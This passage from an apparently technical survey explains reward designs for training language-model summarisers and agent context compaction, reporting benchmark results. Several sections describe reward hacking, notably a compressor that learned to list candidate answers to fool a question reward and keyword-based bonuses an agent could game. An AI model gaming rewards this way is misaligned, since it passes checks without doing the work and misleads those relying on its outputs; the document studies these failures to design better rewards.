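where $f(q, t, s)$ is the ranking model's score for query $q$ when it reads title $t$ and summary $s$, and $l$ is its score when it reads the full description instead. Suppose the full description gives a score of 0.2. A summary that raises the score to 0.9 earns −0.7, so the summariser gains nothing by overselling a product. If the reward were simply the ranking score, the best strategy would be to make every product look relevant to every query.

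The summariser doesn't get the query, because Walmart needs one summary for each of billions of products, many of which have no recorded queries. The training queries came from search logs, so they reflected what shoppers look for.

Yadav and colleagues tested the summaries on 133,000 pairs of queries and products that people had rated for relevance. Compared with titles alone, full descriptions improved a standard measure of the top five results by 0.33%, untrained summaries by 0.39% and trained summaries by 0.80%. For rare queries, trained summaries improved it by 1.03%. The trained summaries beat the full descriptions even though they were trained only to match them, perhaps because the test cut off long inputs, so the ranking model received only part of some descriptions.

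In a 14-day trial with shoppers, orders per visitor rose by 0.26%, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The value of sales rose by 0.29%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.15). These effects are small, but few studies of summary rewards measure a real outcome.

When a program writes the questions, its rules determine what the summariser learns to include. Scialom and colleagues' program makes questions by hiding names, so a summary gets no reward for explaining why something happened. Laban and colleagues hide the 15 words most characteristic of an article, and suggest hiding all the numbers in financial documents.

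### What the reader can answer without the summary

A reader model can answer some questions from its own knowledge. In the table above, the 14-billion-parameter reader answered 53% of the TriviaQA questions without any documents. Crediting a summary with those answers would make it look far more informative than it is.

Laban and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a baseline. Their reader gets the summary and the article with its characteristic words blanked out, and has to fill in the blanks. Since it can guess some words from the surrounding text, the score is

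$$\text{accuracy with the summary} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

With an empty summary, the reader filled in 33.4% of the blanks correctly. Headlines raised this to 47.8%, for a score of 14.4 points. Human-written summaries of about 46 words raised it to 72.6%, for a score of 39.2 points.

Subtracting the baseline makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't change what the summariser learns. Training compares summaries of the same article, which all share the same baseline, so it cancels out, just as the pre-reading score does in the comprehension test described earlier.

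The choice of questions does affect training, because a question that the reader always gets right cannot distinguish a good summary from a bad one. Yadav and colleagues therefore kept only examples in which the description noticeably changed the ranking score. In the imitation stage, Cui and colleagues kept DeepSeek-V3's summaries only if they improved the reader's answer. When the reader was right without a summary but wrong with one, they trained the summariser to write nothing.

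In the experiment with simulated students, the researchers revealed two of each student's misconceptions during training, either to the summariser or to the reader, and then tested both models without this information. Accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.0% when the summariser had been given the misconceptions, but only from 79.4% to 79.9% when the reader had. The researchers conclude that the information helps the summariser learn. A summary may also earn little reward for pointing out a misconception that is already in the reader's prompt.

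### How a compressor gamed its questions

In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to shorten text before a larger and more expensive model reads it. The user sets the length, such as 30% of the original. The compressor doesn't see the questions, because one compressed text has to serve any later question. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4.1-mini's compressions of meeting transcripts, and then trained it with GRPO.

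The first reward was the kind described above. A reader model answered a question from the compressed text, and a program checked the answer against the correct one. The compressor learned to write out many possible answers instead of compressing the transcript.

The hospital memo shows why this works. Suppose the summary is "Ward B, 5, 12, 17 March". The reader can answer which ward had the faulty pump and until what date the hospital has withdrawn the pumps, because the list contains only one ward and one date. It has to guess which number is the overdose and which is the number of pumps. If it guesses at random, it answers three of the four questions correctly on average, for a reward of 0.75. The summary that named the wrong ward got the same reward, though the list doesn't mention a pump. The answer check gives full credit for a right answer without testing whether the summary states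 the fact.

Hiding the questions from the compressor did not prevent this. Questions about meetings tend to be about names, dates and amounts, so a compressor can collect likely answers without knowing the exact questions. A list is also short, so a length limit does little to discourage it.

Zakazov and colleagues replaced the reward with one based on probability. The larger model's summary of the original text serves as the target, and the reward depends on how probable that target is when the model gets the compressed text instead. If the target has tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, $q$ is the instruction to summarise and $x_C$ is the compressed text, the reward is

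$$R_{\text{qual}} = \frac{1}{1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(a_i \mid q, x_C, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})}.$$

If the model gives each target token a probability of 0.9, the reward is 0.90. At a probability of 0.37 it is 0.50, and at 0.05 it is 0.25.

This reduces the benefit of listing candidates for two reasons. The target is connected prose, so the compressed text has to help the model predict who did what, not just the names. And if the list contains ten names, the model may have to spread its probability over all of them, which lowers the reward even if the right name is slightly more likely than the others. An exact-match reward would give full credit in that case.

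The new reward also has weaknesses. It gives little or no credit for details that the target summary omits, and it rewards reproducing the target's errors. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) argue in *MaxIM* that a summariser can make a target more probable by inventing plausible text that fits it.

A second reward controls length. It is 1 minus the amount by which the compressed text exceeds the requested share of the original, so a text at 35% instead of 30% loses 0.05. Even with this seemingly mild penalty, the trained compressor stayed within about 3 percentage points of the requested length on meeting transcripts.

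It also kept more useful information, even though the new reward no longer used questions. At a requested length of 30%, the reader answered 35% of the questions about meetings correctly from its texts, compared with 20% from the untrained compressor's texts, which were somewhat shorter. A rival method that only deletes tokens reached 33%.

The gain did not extend to questions about other long documents, where the score stayed at 0.18 or 0.19 whether the compressor kept 10%, 30% or 50% of the text. GPT-4.1-mini's compressions scored 0.22 at nearly the same length as the compressor's 50% versions. Training on meetings may have taught the compressor what matters in a meeting more than how to compress in general.

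### Changing the reader

Freezing the reader prevents it from developing a private code with the summariser, but the summariser could still learn phrases that happen to work well on that one model. A developer can test for this by swapping in another reader after training.

When Cui and colleagues replaced their reader with Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from a different company, the summaries still outperformed the five full documents. The margins were 3.1 points on Natural Questions (3.0 with the original reader), 1.8 on TriviaQA (1.5), 0.7 on HotpotQA (0.7) and 6.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA (7.1). Zakazov and colleagues found that their compressed texts kept their advantage over the token-deleting method when Gemma 3 models of several sizes predicted the target summaries.

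This is good evidence against dependence on a single reader, but it doesn't rule out gaming. Any capable language model can pick a plausible answer from a list, so a compressor that lists possible answers would also pass the test. For Walmart the issue hardly arises unless the company replaces its ranking model, because the same model supplies the reward and uses the summaries.

A developer can probably train with a fairly cheap reader, but a very weak one would misread good summaries and add noise to the reward. In the work on simulated students, when GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, GPT-4o predicted 80.9% of the students' results correctly, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini 82.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter model 71.5%. When the 3-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions and GPT-4o read them, accuracy was only 64.9%, so a strong reader could not make up for a poor description. Given a perfect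 description, GPT-4o was right 98% of the time, which means most of its errors came from the descriptions.

### Errors that no question touches

A question reward depends only on the parts of a summary that the reader needs for its answers. One of Cui and colleagues' examples asks when the US stopped drafting soldiers for the Vietnam War. The untrained summariser wrongly wrote "late 1972". The trained one gave the correct year, 1973, and the reader answered correctly. But the trained summariser also wrote that the draft system was "later updated to include draft priority numbers", while the retrieved text describes a drawing for such numbers in February 1972. This mistake did not affect the reader's answer, so it would not have lowered the summariser's reward in training.

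More questions would catch more of these errors, but the reader model has to answer each one. Even when a question covers an error, the usual scoring scores the error the same as an omission, as it did with the hospital summary that named the wrong ward.

Jeong and colleagues use a scoring rule that separates the two. A wrong answer loses a third of a point, while a reply of "too little information" scores 0. Under this rule, the summary that names the wrong ward would score 0.67 and the one that leaves the ward out would score 0.75, provided the reader replies "too little information" to the question about the ward. A hospital might well want a larger penalty for wrong answers.

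### Text that only a model can read easily

The reward also doesn't measure how easily a person can read the summary. Zakazov and colleagues' compressor, trained with the improved reward, condensed a sales report to "SMB segment grew 8% below target 10% due competition". In the original, the segment grew by 8%, slightly below its 10% target, but a person could easily take the short version to mean that growth missed the target by 8%. In a legal text, the compressor shortened the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act to "FEPA" instead of the usual "FERPA". This style may be acceptable when only another model will read the summary.

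Scialom and colleagues argued that a question reward favours readable text to some extent, because a reader model trained on ordinary language has to find the answer in it. Their correlations on existing summaries support this. But when they trained with a reward that weighted the two question scores and word overlap equally, readability fell from 7.07 to 5.94, which they attribute mainly to word overlap. A question reward probably favours readable text less now, because today's language models are much better than their 2019 reader at understanding clipped or jumbled text.

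Laban and colleagues expected no such protection, because their program never blanks out words like "the" and a summary gains nothing by including them. They added a fluency score from a language model, weighted 1 against 5 for the blank-filling score. The summariser still began to repeat itself, leave sentences unfinished and reuse one sentence pattern, "X talks with Y about the Z", for every article. They then deducted 2 points for each of these faults, enough for a single fault to cancel the roughly 2 points (5 × 0.392) that a typical human-written summary earns for its content.

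Cui and colleagues suggest using a different reward when a task has no short correct answer. For summarisation, they propose scoring coverage and factual consistency, with penalties for invented content. This would bring back the explicit criteria that scoring a reader model's answers was meant to replace.

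## Rewarding summaries that an AI agent writes for its own later work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. When the record of its work gets too long, the agent can write a summary, discard most of the record and continue from the summary. Developers call this context compaction. Because the agent uses its own summaries to continue the task, its success at the task can serve as a downstream-task reward for writing them.

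### Why models summarise their own work

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and each step an agent takes adds to its record. A larger limit requires more compute, and models often become unreliable long before they reach it. Cao and Xie gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a prompt with 64 unrelated multiplication problems to solve in order. Its accuracy was 46.9% overall but below 5% on the last few problems, which were no harder than the first. When a program cut the text every 2,048 tokens and kept only the question and the last 256 tokens, overall accuracy rose to 74.0%.

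Simply discarding old text can help with multiplication problems, which don't depend on each other, but an agent repairing software may need a file name that it found a hundred steps earlier. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) kept one coding agent fixed and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. The agent solved between 49.0% and 55.5% of 200 real software problems, depending on the summariser.

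### One result for many steps

The simplest reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, with the same value for every step of the run. *ReSum* (2025) describes a search agent trained this way. A judge model marks the final answer right or wrong, and all parts of the run share the resulting advantage. (According to Li, Hou and colleagues, this trains the agent to work from summaries but not to write them.)

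Rewarding every summary by the run's final result creates the credit assignment problem. Suppose a coding agent takes 150 steps, writes three summaries and fails. The second summary may have left out a file name, or all three may have been good and the agent made a mistake at step 140. The reward is the same in both cases, so training makes good summaries less likely along with any bad one. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck in reinforcement learning for language models and says it gets worse as runs become more complex.

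The errors average out, but this can take many runs. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time with a good summary and 10% of the time with a bad one, it takes about 30 runs with each before the expected difference is twice its standard error. GRPO often compares only eight runs. On a hard task all eight may fail, which leaves no training signal. Jeong and colleagues similarly argue that on long tasks, rewards come too rarely and too late for a summariser to learn which details matter.

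### Training on final success

*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by not rewarding the summaries. In the paper, a 4-billion-parameter model works on mathematics problems in rounds. In each round the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs and discards the reasoning. The next round starts from the problem and the summary. On problems from HMMT, a student competition, twelve rounds raised the untrained model's accuracy from 39.8% to 56.7%, and training raised it to 66.3%.

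This training rewards the reasoning in each round for reaching the correct answer. Nearly every round ends with an answer, so each can have its own reward, and there is no need to divide the credit for one result among several rounds. But a round gets no credit for exploring an idea that only helps in a later round.

Wu and colleagues also tried rewarding each summary by the share of later attempts starting from it that were correct. Training on this reward alone didn't improve the model, and combining it with the usual training gave a worse result than the usual training by itself. They blame credit assignment, since a faithful summary scores zero if the problem is too hard to finish in the next round. Summaries can also score zero by chance. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the model makes eight attempts from each summary, this happens to 43% of summaries.

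This experiment was preliminary, and the summaries may still have had room to improve. When Wu and colleagues changed the instructions for writing them, very short summaries led to lower accuracy than summaries of two paragraphs or more.

Li, Hou and colleagues had more success with coding agents. They give the final reward to every action and summary, and avoid a separate score for summary quality because it might overlook details the agent needs. They use PPO, whose second network estimates the outcome from the text the agent currently has. A success therefore counts for more when the run looked likely to fail.

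They also correct for distance. Their program processes the stretches between summaries separately, which makes the final result seem to follow immediately after each one. To undo this, they multiply the advantage of each token by

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N},$$

where $\gamma\lambda$ is a discount slightly below 1 and $N$ is the number of tokens the agent generated in later stretches. With a discount of 0.9999 and 10,000 later tokens, the advantage shrinks to 37% of its size. Early summaries thus get less of the credit and less of the blame.

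The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks). All the models used summaries during the test.

| Training | SWE-bench, 106B model | Terminal-Bench, 106B model | SWE-bench, 30B model | Terminal-Bench, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Actions only | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
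| Actions and summaries | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from training the actions. Training the summaries added 1.5 to 1.9 points, which is about as large as the variation between test runs. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the gain came from training the summaries. Training the summaries also made them longer and more detailed, while training only the actions made them shorter.

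The way the method divides credit strongly affected the results. Without the distance correction, the larger model's scores fell to 63.0 and 22.5. A GRPO-based method that gave every part of a run the same advantage reached only 61.8 and 21.3, hardly better than no training. The team's method has since been used in training GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

It isn't clear why rewarding summaries worked here but failed in *Reasoning Cache*. One possible reason is the better division of credit. Another is that a mathematics model can often rederive a lost result, while a coding agent that loses an error message may have to repeat many steps to find it. Summary quality would then affect success more in coding, making the reward a clearer signal.

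*Self-Credit* (2026) uses the summary to divide credit among the agent's other steps. The agent must end each summary with a list of the decisive steps, usually two to five. A run with an invalid list gets a reward of zero. The method assigns credit in more detail without another model, but it relies on the agent's own account of which steps mattered.

### Comparing runs with and without a summary

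*ReSum* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides the credit experimentally. The method shares only its name with the 2025 search agent. It trains a model to stop and sum up its reasoning while it solves a mathematics problem, using phrases such as "in summary". The model keeps all its earlier reasoning, so a poor summary doesn't remove any information. Restating its findings so far is meant to help the model recover from mistakes. In a pilot study, the team cut off incorrect solutions partway and had the model continue. Inserting a summary phrase at the cut improved accuracy by up to 30%.

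During training, the model first writes several complete solutions. Where a solution contains a spontaneous summary, a program deletes the summary phrase and has the model continue again from that point. At other, randomly chosen points, the program inserts a summary phrase and has the model continue from there. The two versions have identical text up to the branch, so comparing their results gives better evidence about the summary than comparing unrelated runs.

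A correct answer earns 1, and a run with summaries also gets a small bonus. With $n_s$ spontaneous summaries and $n_i$ inserted ones, the reward is

$$R = \text{correct} + \frac{0.2\,n_s + 0.05\,n_i}{n_s + n_i}.$$

The bonus is an average, so it never exceeds 0.2, and the model can't increase it just by writing more summaries. The bonus doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct.

The method then compares each reward with two groups, the runs with summaries and the runs without, and adds the two advantages. Suppose four runs contain a spontaneous summary and two of them are correct, while four runs have no summary and one of them is correct:

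| Run | Reward | Compared with summary runs | Compared with other runs | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with summary | 1.2 | +1.00 | +2.19 | +3.19 |
| Correct, no summary | 1.0 | +0.60 | +1.73 | +2.33 |
| Wrong, with summary | 0.2 | −1.00 | −0.12 | −1.12 |
| Wrong, no summary | 0 | −1.40 | −0.58 | −1.98 |

Correctness matters far more than the bonus here. However, the program detects summaries by keywords, so an agent can earn the bonus by including those keywords even if its summary is poor.

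A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 41.6% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.6% for ordinary GRPO. Its solutions were about 18.6% shorter than those from the best competing method. When Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced the two-group comparison with ordinary GRPO, accuracy fell to 40.5%. Without the branches at spontaneous summaries, it fell to 38.9%, so the branches contributed most of the gain. The ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. Solutions were limited to 4,096 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about work too long to fit in a model's context.

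### A separate score for each summary

Another way to reduce the credit problem is to score a summary soon after the agent writes it. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SuffiCE*, do this by delaying its use. When the record reaches a set length, the agent writes a summary but takes three more actions with the full record still available. A program then calculates how probable the same actions would have been if the agent had had only the summary. Writing $H$ for the full record, $H'$ for the shortened one and $\sigma$ for the three actions, the reward is

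$$R = \log \pi_\theta(\sigma \mid H') - \log \pi_\theta(\sigma \mid H),$$

averaged over the tokens of the actions. A score near zero means that the summary preserved what the agent needed for these actions, and a strongly negative score means that it lost something.

An agent could get a score of zero by copying the whole record into the summary, so Xue and colleagues add a length penalty that starts at 512 tokens and reaches its maximum at 1,024. The summary's total advantage combines this penalty, the score above and the task's final result. Even if every run fails, the summaries have different scores, so the agent can still learn from them.

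They tested two models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. These are the results for the smaller one, which has 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Household tasks (success rate) | Shopping (score) | Science (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result, no summaries | 78.1 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| Final result, with summaries | 81.0 | 77.1 | 72.8 |
| Final result plus summary score | 87.6 | 84.4 | 79.6 |

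On the shopping tasks, an agent that learned to summarise from the final result alone did worse than one that never summarised. An agent trained with the summary score did better than the one that never summarised. The 7-billion-parameter model also did best with the summary score on all three sets of tasks.

On the science tasks, the larger model scored 81.5 with summaries trained only on the final result, about the same as the 81.2 it scored when a program kept the latest exchange and deleted the rest. It scored 85.1 when the summaries were also trained on the summary score. Those summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 60 for the ones trained only on the final result. But Xue and colleagues' method also keeps the three delayed actions word for word after applying the summary, so the reward may not account for the whole difference.

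### Delta-KL: scoring a summary without correct answers

Cao and Xie do not use the final result at all. Their premise is that a model which fails in long contexts still reasons well in short ones, so its behaviour in a short context can serve as the standard. A frozen solver does the reasoning, and they train a separate summariser to condense it.

The solver reasons for 4,096 tokens before a program interrupts it. The last 128 tokens stay as they are, and the summariser condenses the rest into at most 512 tokens. Each summary begins with the words "Okay, so let me recap where I am," and the solver continues from the summary and those last 128 tokens as if it had written both.

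To train the summariser, Cao and Xie first let the solver write eight continuations of up to 1,024 tokens from the full reasoning. They store these and use them to score every candidate summary. Let $a$ be the full reasoning, $s$ the summary plus the last 128 tokens, and $y_i$ token number $i$ of a continuation. With the question left out of the notation, the change in the solver's prediction of that token is

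$$\Delta_i(s) = \log P(y_i \mid s, y_{<i}) - \log P(y_i \mid a, y_{<i}).$$

If the solver gives a token a probability of 0.9 after the full reasoning and 0.45 after the summary, the token's log-probability changes by −0.69. The average change over all tokens estimates the negative KL divergence between the solver's continuations from the full reasoning and from the summary, which is why the reward is called Delta-KL.

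This plain average turned out to favour copying the end of the reasoning. Most tokens follow from the text just before them, so a copy of the last few hundred tokens predicts them well even if it omits a result from much earlier. Cao and Xie therefore measure how well such a copy does, using the last 640 tokens, and give each token the weight

$$w_i = \max\bigl(0,\, -\Delta_i(\text{copy})\bigr).$$

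A token that the solver can predict just as well from the copy gets a weight of zero. The reward for one continuation is then

$$R(s) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \min(\Delta_i(s),\, 0)}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and the summary's score is the average over the continuations. In words, the reward measures how much worse the solver's predictions become with the summary, counting only the tokens that recent text can't predict as well as the full reasoning. The minimum prevents better predictions of some tokens from making up for worse predictions of others. A summary that reaches the length limit loses a further 1 point.

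An invented example shows the effect of the weights. A continuation has three routine tokens and one number from early in the reasoning. After the full reasoning, the solver gives each a probability of 0.9. After the copy, the routine tokens stay at 0.9 but the number drops to 0.1. After a summary that includes the number but rewords the recent steps, the routine tokens drop to 0.4 and the number to 0.8.

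| State | Change for each routine token | Change for the number | Plain average | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of recent text | 0 | −2.20 | −0.55 | −2.20 |
| Summary | −0.81 | −0.12 | −0.64 | −0.12 |

The plain average prefers the copy, and the weighted reward strongly prefers the summary.

Delta-KL avoids much of the noise in outcome rewards because it scores all candidate summaries on the same stored continuations, so one summary can't outscore another just because the solver had a luckier attempt. But the reward uses the solver's next steps as the standard whether or not they are right, so a summary that preserves a mistaken line of reasoning can score well. It also doesn't directly reward keeping a detail that the solver needs only after the next 1,024 tokens.

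### Results with a 32,000-token budget

Cao and Xie tested the method on three sets of competition mathematics problems with two solvers, and on three kinds of logic puzzle with the larger solver. They compared it with unbroken reasoning, an untrained summariser, the rounds of *Reasoning Cache*, and Delethink, which mostly carries over recent text instead of a summary. None of the solvers had extra training for these methods. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the solver could generate 32,000 tokens:

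| Problems and solver | Unbroken | Untrained summariser | Reasoning Cache | Delethink | Trained summariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, 1.5B | 24.0 | 27.3 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 28.5 |
| BeyondAIME, 1.5B | 9.8 | 10.4 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 11.9 |
| HMMT, 1.5B | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| AIME, 4B | 53.4 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 61.1 |
| BeyondAIME, 4B | 31.8 | 35.2 | 36.8 | 34.9 | 36.6 |
| HMMT, 4B | 29.9 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
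| Zebra puzzles, 4B | 48.1 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| Sokoban, 4B | 37.5 | 34.0 | 39.9 | 35.7 | 41.6 |
| Futoshiki, 4B | 45.2 | 34.2 | 42.4 | 45.9 | 46.1 |

The trained summariser beat both unbroken reasoning (by up to 7.7 points) and the untrained summariser (by up to 12.0 points) in all nine settings. *Reasoning Cache* did slightly better than the trained summariser on BeyondAIME with the larger solver and on HMMT with the smaller one, where Delethink was also ahead, by 0.1 point.

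In mathematics, most of the improvement over unbroken reasoning came from using summaries, even without training the summariser. Training added only 0.5 to 1.7 points, and several of these differences are within the margin of error. The average gain over all 220 problems is clearer, at 1.3 points with the smaller solver and 1.5 with the larger, each with a standard error of 0.5. Training made a much bigger difference on the puzzles. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, summaries from an untrained summariser lowered the solver's score by 11 points, and training did little more than make up for this loss.

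The multiplication task shows how a poor summary can make the solver stop early. In one run, the program interrupted the solver during the 13th problem. The untrained summariser recorded only the current multiplication, and the solver finished it and stopped, treating it as the whole task. The trained summariser also recorded that problems 1 to 12 were done, and the solver went on to get 63 of the 64 right. Across all runs, 90.0% of the trained summariser's summaries included which problems were done, compared with 51.8% of the untrained summariser's. Accuracy was 82.2% with the trained summariser, 72.9% with the untrained one and 87.5% with a program that wrote perfect progress notes.

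### What the summariser learned

The summaries improved on two qualities that explicit-criteria rewards often target, even though Delta-KL doesn't score any named quality. Cao and Xie used fixed programs to extract items such as numbers, coordinates and moves from the reasoning and the summaries. They measured the share of items in the reasoning that a summary kept, and the share of items in the summary that were missing from the reasoning or contradicted it ("bad items").

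| Setting | Source items kept: before → after training | Bad items: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B solver | 22% → 27% | 29.5% → 6.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B solver | 23% → 24% | 31.6% → 15.5% |
| Zebra | 23% → 38% | 20.7% → 6.7% |
| Sokoban | 53% → 59% | 3.3% → 0.9% |
| Futoshiki | 33% → 57% | 12.3% → 2.4% |

Many of the factual-consistency rewards described earlier reduced errors but also made summaries less detailed. Here errors fell and coverage rose, probably because the solver's predictions get worse whether a summary omits a needed result or gets it wrong. There is still no penalty for omitting items the solver no longer needs, so keeping only 27% of the items isn't necessarily a fault.

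Trained summaries also reached the length limit less often, which raises the question of whether they were better only because they were complete. An ablation on AIME problems, with a smaller summariser of 1.7 billion parameters and the larger solver, suggests not:

| Summariser | Summaries cut off at the limit | Median length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.6% | 502 | 55.3% |
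| Untrained, shorter target and higher limit | 31.8% | 513 | 54.6% |
| Trained on the length penalty only | 1.7% | 139 | 48.1% |
| Trained on the full reward | 24.5% | 419 | 59.3% |

Halving the number of cut-off summaries without training didn't help. Training on the length penalty alone almost eliminated them but lowered accuracy by 7 points, because the summaries became too short. The prediction score therefore accounts for the gain. The ablation omits the unweighted version of that score, so it doesn't measure how much the reweighting contributed.

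### When the solver has more time

With a budget of 128,000 tokens, the trained summariser's lead over unbroken reasoning grew to 10.3 points on AIME with the larger solver, even though the summariser had learned only from 4,096-token stretches. But across all the mathematics problems, its lead over the untrained summariser fell from 1.6 points at 32,000 tokens to zero. Cao and Xie suggest that a solver with more time can work out again what a poor summary omitted. On Sokoban and Futoshiki, the trained summariser still led the untrained one by 6.6 and 9.4 points.

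*Reasoning Cache* also gained from the larger budget. It beat the trained summariser by 4.2 points on mathematics with the larger solver and by 2.6 on Zebra puzzles, but was 1.9 points behind on mathematics with the smaller solver and 6.1 behind on Futoshiki. Part of its advantage comes from continuing after it has found an answer, while the other methods stop. On mathematics with the larger solver, it reached 52.2% after eight rounds but would have reached only 42.9% by stopping at the first round that ended on its own. With the extra rounds, it took an average of 3.7 minutes per problem, compared with 1.9 for the trained summariser. The extra rounds also lowered accuracy on Futoshiki, where a false conclusion that the puzzle had no solution sometimes passed from one summary to the next. Stopping at the first complete answer would have given *Reasoning Cache* 49.9% on Futoshiki, ahead of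 the trained summariser's 47.2%.

Even perfect summaries can't help much if each round is too long for the solver. On problems 57 to 63 of the multiplication task, *Reasoning Cache* reached only 28% after eight rounds, even though a program gave it an accurate list of all its earlier answers. The trained summariser reached 80% in a single run with less than half the budget, because it interrupted the solver before its reasoning broke down. Cao and Xie propose using Delta-KL to train the summaries in *Reasoning Cache*, which still have no working reward. Delta-KL would need some adaptation, because the 16,000-token rounds in *Reasoning Cache* are longer than the contexts in which the solver's own predictions are a reliable standard.

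## Rewards that measure retained information without a task

A downstream-task reward needs a task, but a summariser often has to write before anyone knows what the summary will be used for. An adviser who briefs a politician can't foresee every decision the briefing will inform. When a coding agent condenses its record, it is unclear whether it will later need a user's request, an earlier code change or the result of a failed test. Delta-KL only partly solves this problem, because it scores a summary on what the solver does next. Other rewards use no task and instead measure how much of the source a reader can recover from the summary.

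### Rebuilding hidden passages

The blank-filling score of Laban and colleagues was an early reward of this kind, since the blanks come from the article itself. It measures more than copied wording. Human-written summaries of about 46 words scored 39.2 points, while the first 46 words of the same articles scored 31.5. At about 24 words, however, the articles' openings scored slightly higher than the summaries, 20.3 to 19.1. The score also rises with length, even when the extra words are badly written. For one article about Chile, a correct seven-word summary scored 22 points, and a longer one containing "Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit" scored 33.

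*SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the records of AI agents and hides whole passages instead of single words. The agent keeps the recent part of its record, and a 2-billion-parameter summariser replaces the older part with a summary $S$. A program then cuts the older part into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model, the reconstructor, reads $S$, the recent part and the visible blocks, and writes out the hidden ones.

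A judge model compares each rebuilt block with the original. Recall $r_i$ is the share of the original's content that the reconstructor recovered, and precision $p_i$ is the share of the rebuilt content that the original supports. With $\Omega$ for the set of hidden blocks, the reward is

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $|S|$ is the summary's length, $L_{\max}$ the longest length allowed and $\lambda$ the strength of the length penalty.

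Suppose there are two hidden blocks, with recall of 0.5 and 0.3 and precision of 0.9 and 0.7. The first part of the reward is 1.2, out of a maximum of 2. If the summary has half the allowed length and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the reward is 1.15. Doubling the length would lower the reward by another 0.05, so it increases the reward overall only if it raises the first part by more than that. The precision score discourages summaries that make the reconstructor list many possibilities, which is roughly how Cmprsr's compressor exploited its first reward.

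Training took 600 GRPO steps on about 5,000 examples from the records of search and coding agents. It needed no reference summaries, and no agent had to carry out a task.

Hiding half of the blocks worked better than hiding a quarter or three quarters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reconstructor can rely on the visible text when only a quarter is hidden, and that hiding three quarters makes reconstruction too hard and the reward too noisy.

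In use, the summary replaces all of the older text, but even when the program hides half of the blocks during training, the reconstructor can still read the other half. This biases the reward against facts that recur. If a file name occurs in one block, there is a 50% chance that every mention of it is hidden. If it occurs in five blocks, the chance is about 3%, and otherwise the reconstructor can copy the name from a visible block. The name counts in all five blocks when they are all hidden, but its expected credit is still only about a third of that for a name that occurs once. Recurring facts may be the ones the agent needs most, though the recent turns will often contain them too, which makes the bias less serious.

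### Results with agents

Zhang and colleagues tested the summariser with a separate 35-billion-parameter agent. The summariser condensed the record whenever it reached 32,000 tokens. DeepSearchQA is a set of web research questions, scored from 0 to 1 on precision and recall combined. The SWE-bench Verified score is the share of software problems solved.

| What the agent kept | DeepSearchQA | Cost per question | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per problem |
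|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.52 | $0.170 | 0.63 | $0.286 |
| Recent text only | 0.16 | $0.047 | 0.46 | $0.097 |
| Its own summaries | 0.44 | $0.044 | 0.56 | $0.082 |
| Summaries by the untrained 2B model | 0.29 | $0.031 | 0.51 | $0.073 |
| Summaries by CoMem | 0.32 | $0.036 | 0.57 | $0.065 |
| Summaries by SumOne | 0.48 | $0.038 | 0.59 | $0.071 |

On the two tests, SumOne cut costs by 78% and 75% compared with the full record, and scored 0.04 lower on each. Training clearly helped on the search questions, where the same small model had scored only 0.29 before training.

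CoMem learned from the behaviour of agents, so it is the closest system here to a task-trained summariser. SumOne beat it by a wide margin on search and by 0.02 on software. The software difference could easily be chance, because with 500 problems the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 0.03. The comparison is also between two whole systems, so SumOne's higher scores may not be due to its reward.

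In a more controlled comparison of rewards, Zhang and colleagues trained the same 2-billion-parameter model on the same data, but had a judge rate each summary directly. This raised the scores to only 0.41 on search and 0.54 on software. On LongMemEval-S, a set of questions about long chat histories, training with the direct judge lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.36, while training with reconstruction raised it to 0.47. A judge may not notice that a summary leaves something out, but the omission shows up when reconstruction fails. A model with the full chat histories scored 0.77, however, so SumOne's summaries, at about a tenth of the length, still lost much of the information needed to answer the questions. On questions that combine several chats, reconstruction training lowered the score from 0.51 to 0.41.

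Training the agent itself on search and coding tasks removed SumOne's lead on search but not on coding. On search, an agent that wrote its own summaries improved from 0.44 to 0.57, while an agent with SumOne improved from 0.48 to 0.55. On coding, both gained 0.09, reaching 0.65 and 0.68 respectively. A summariser trained without a task may therefore lose its lead when the task is known and the agent can practise it.

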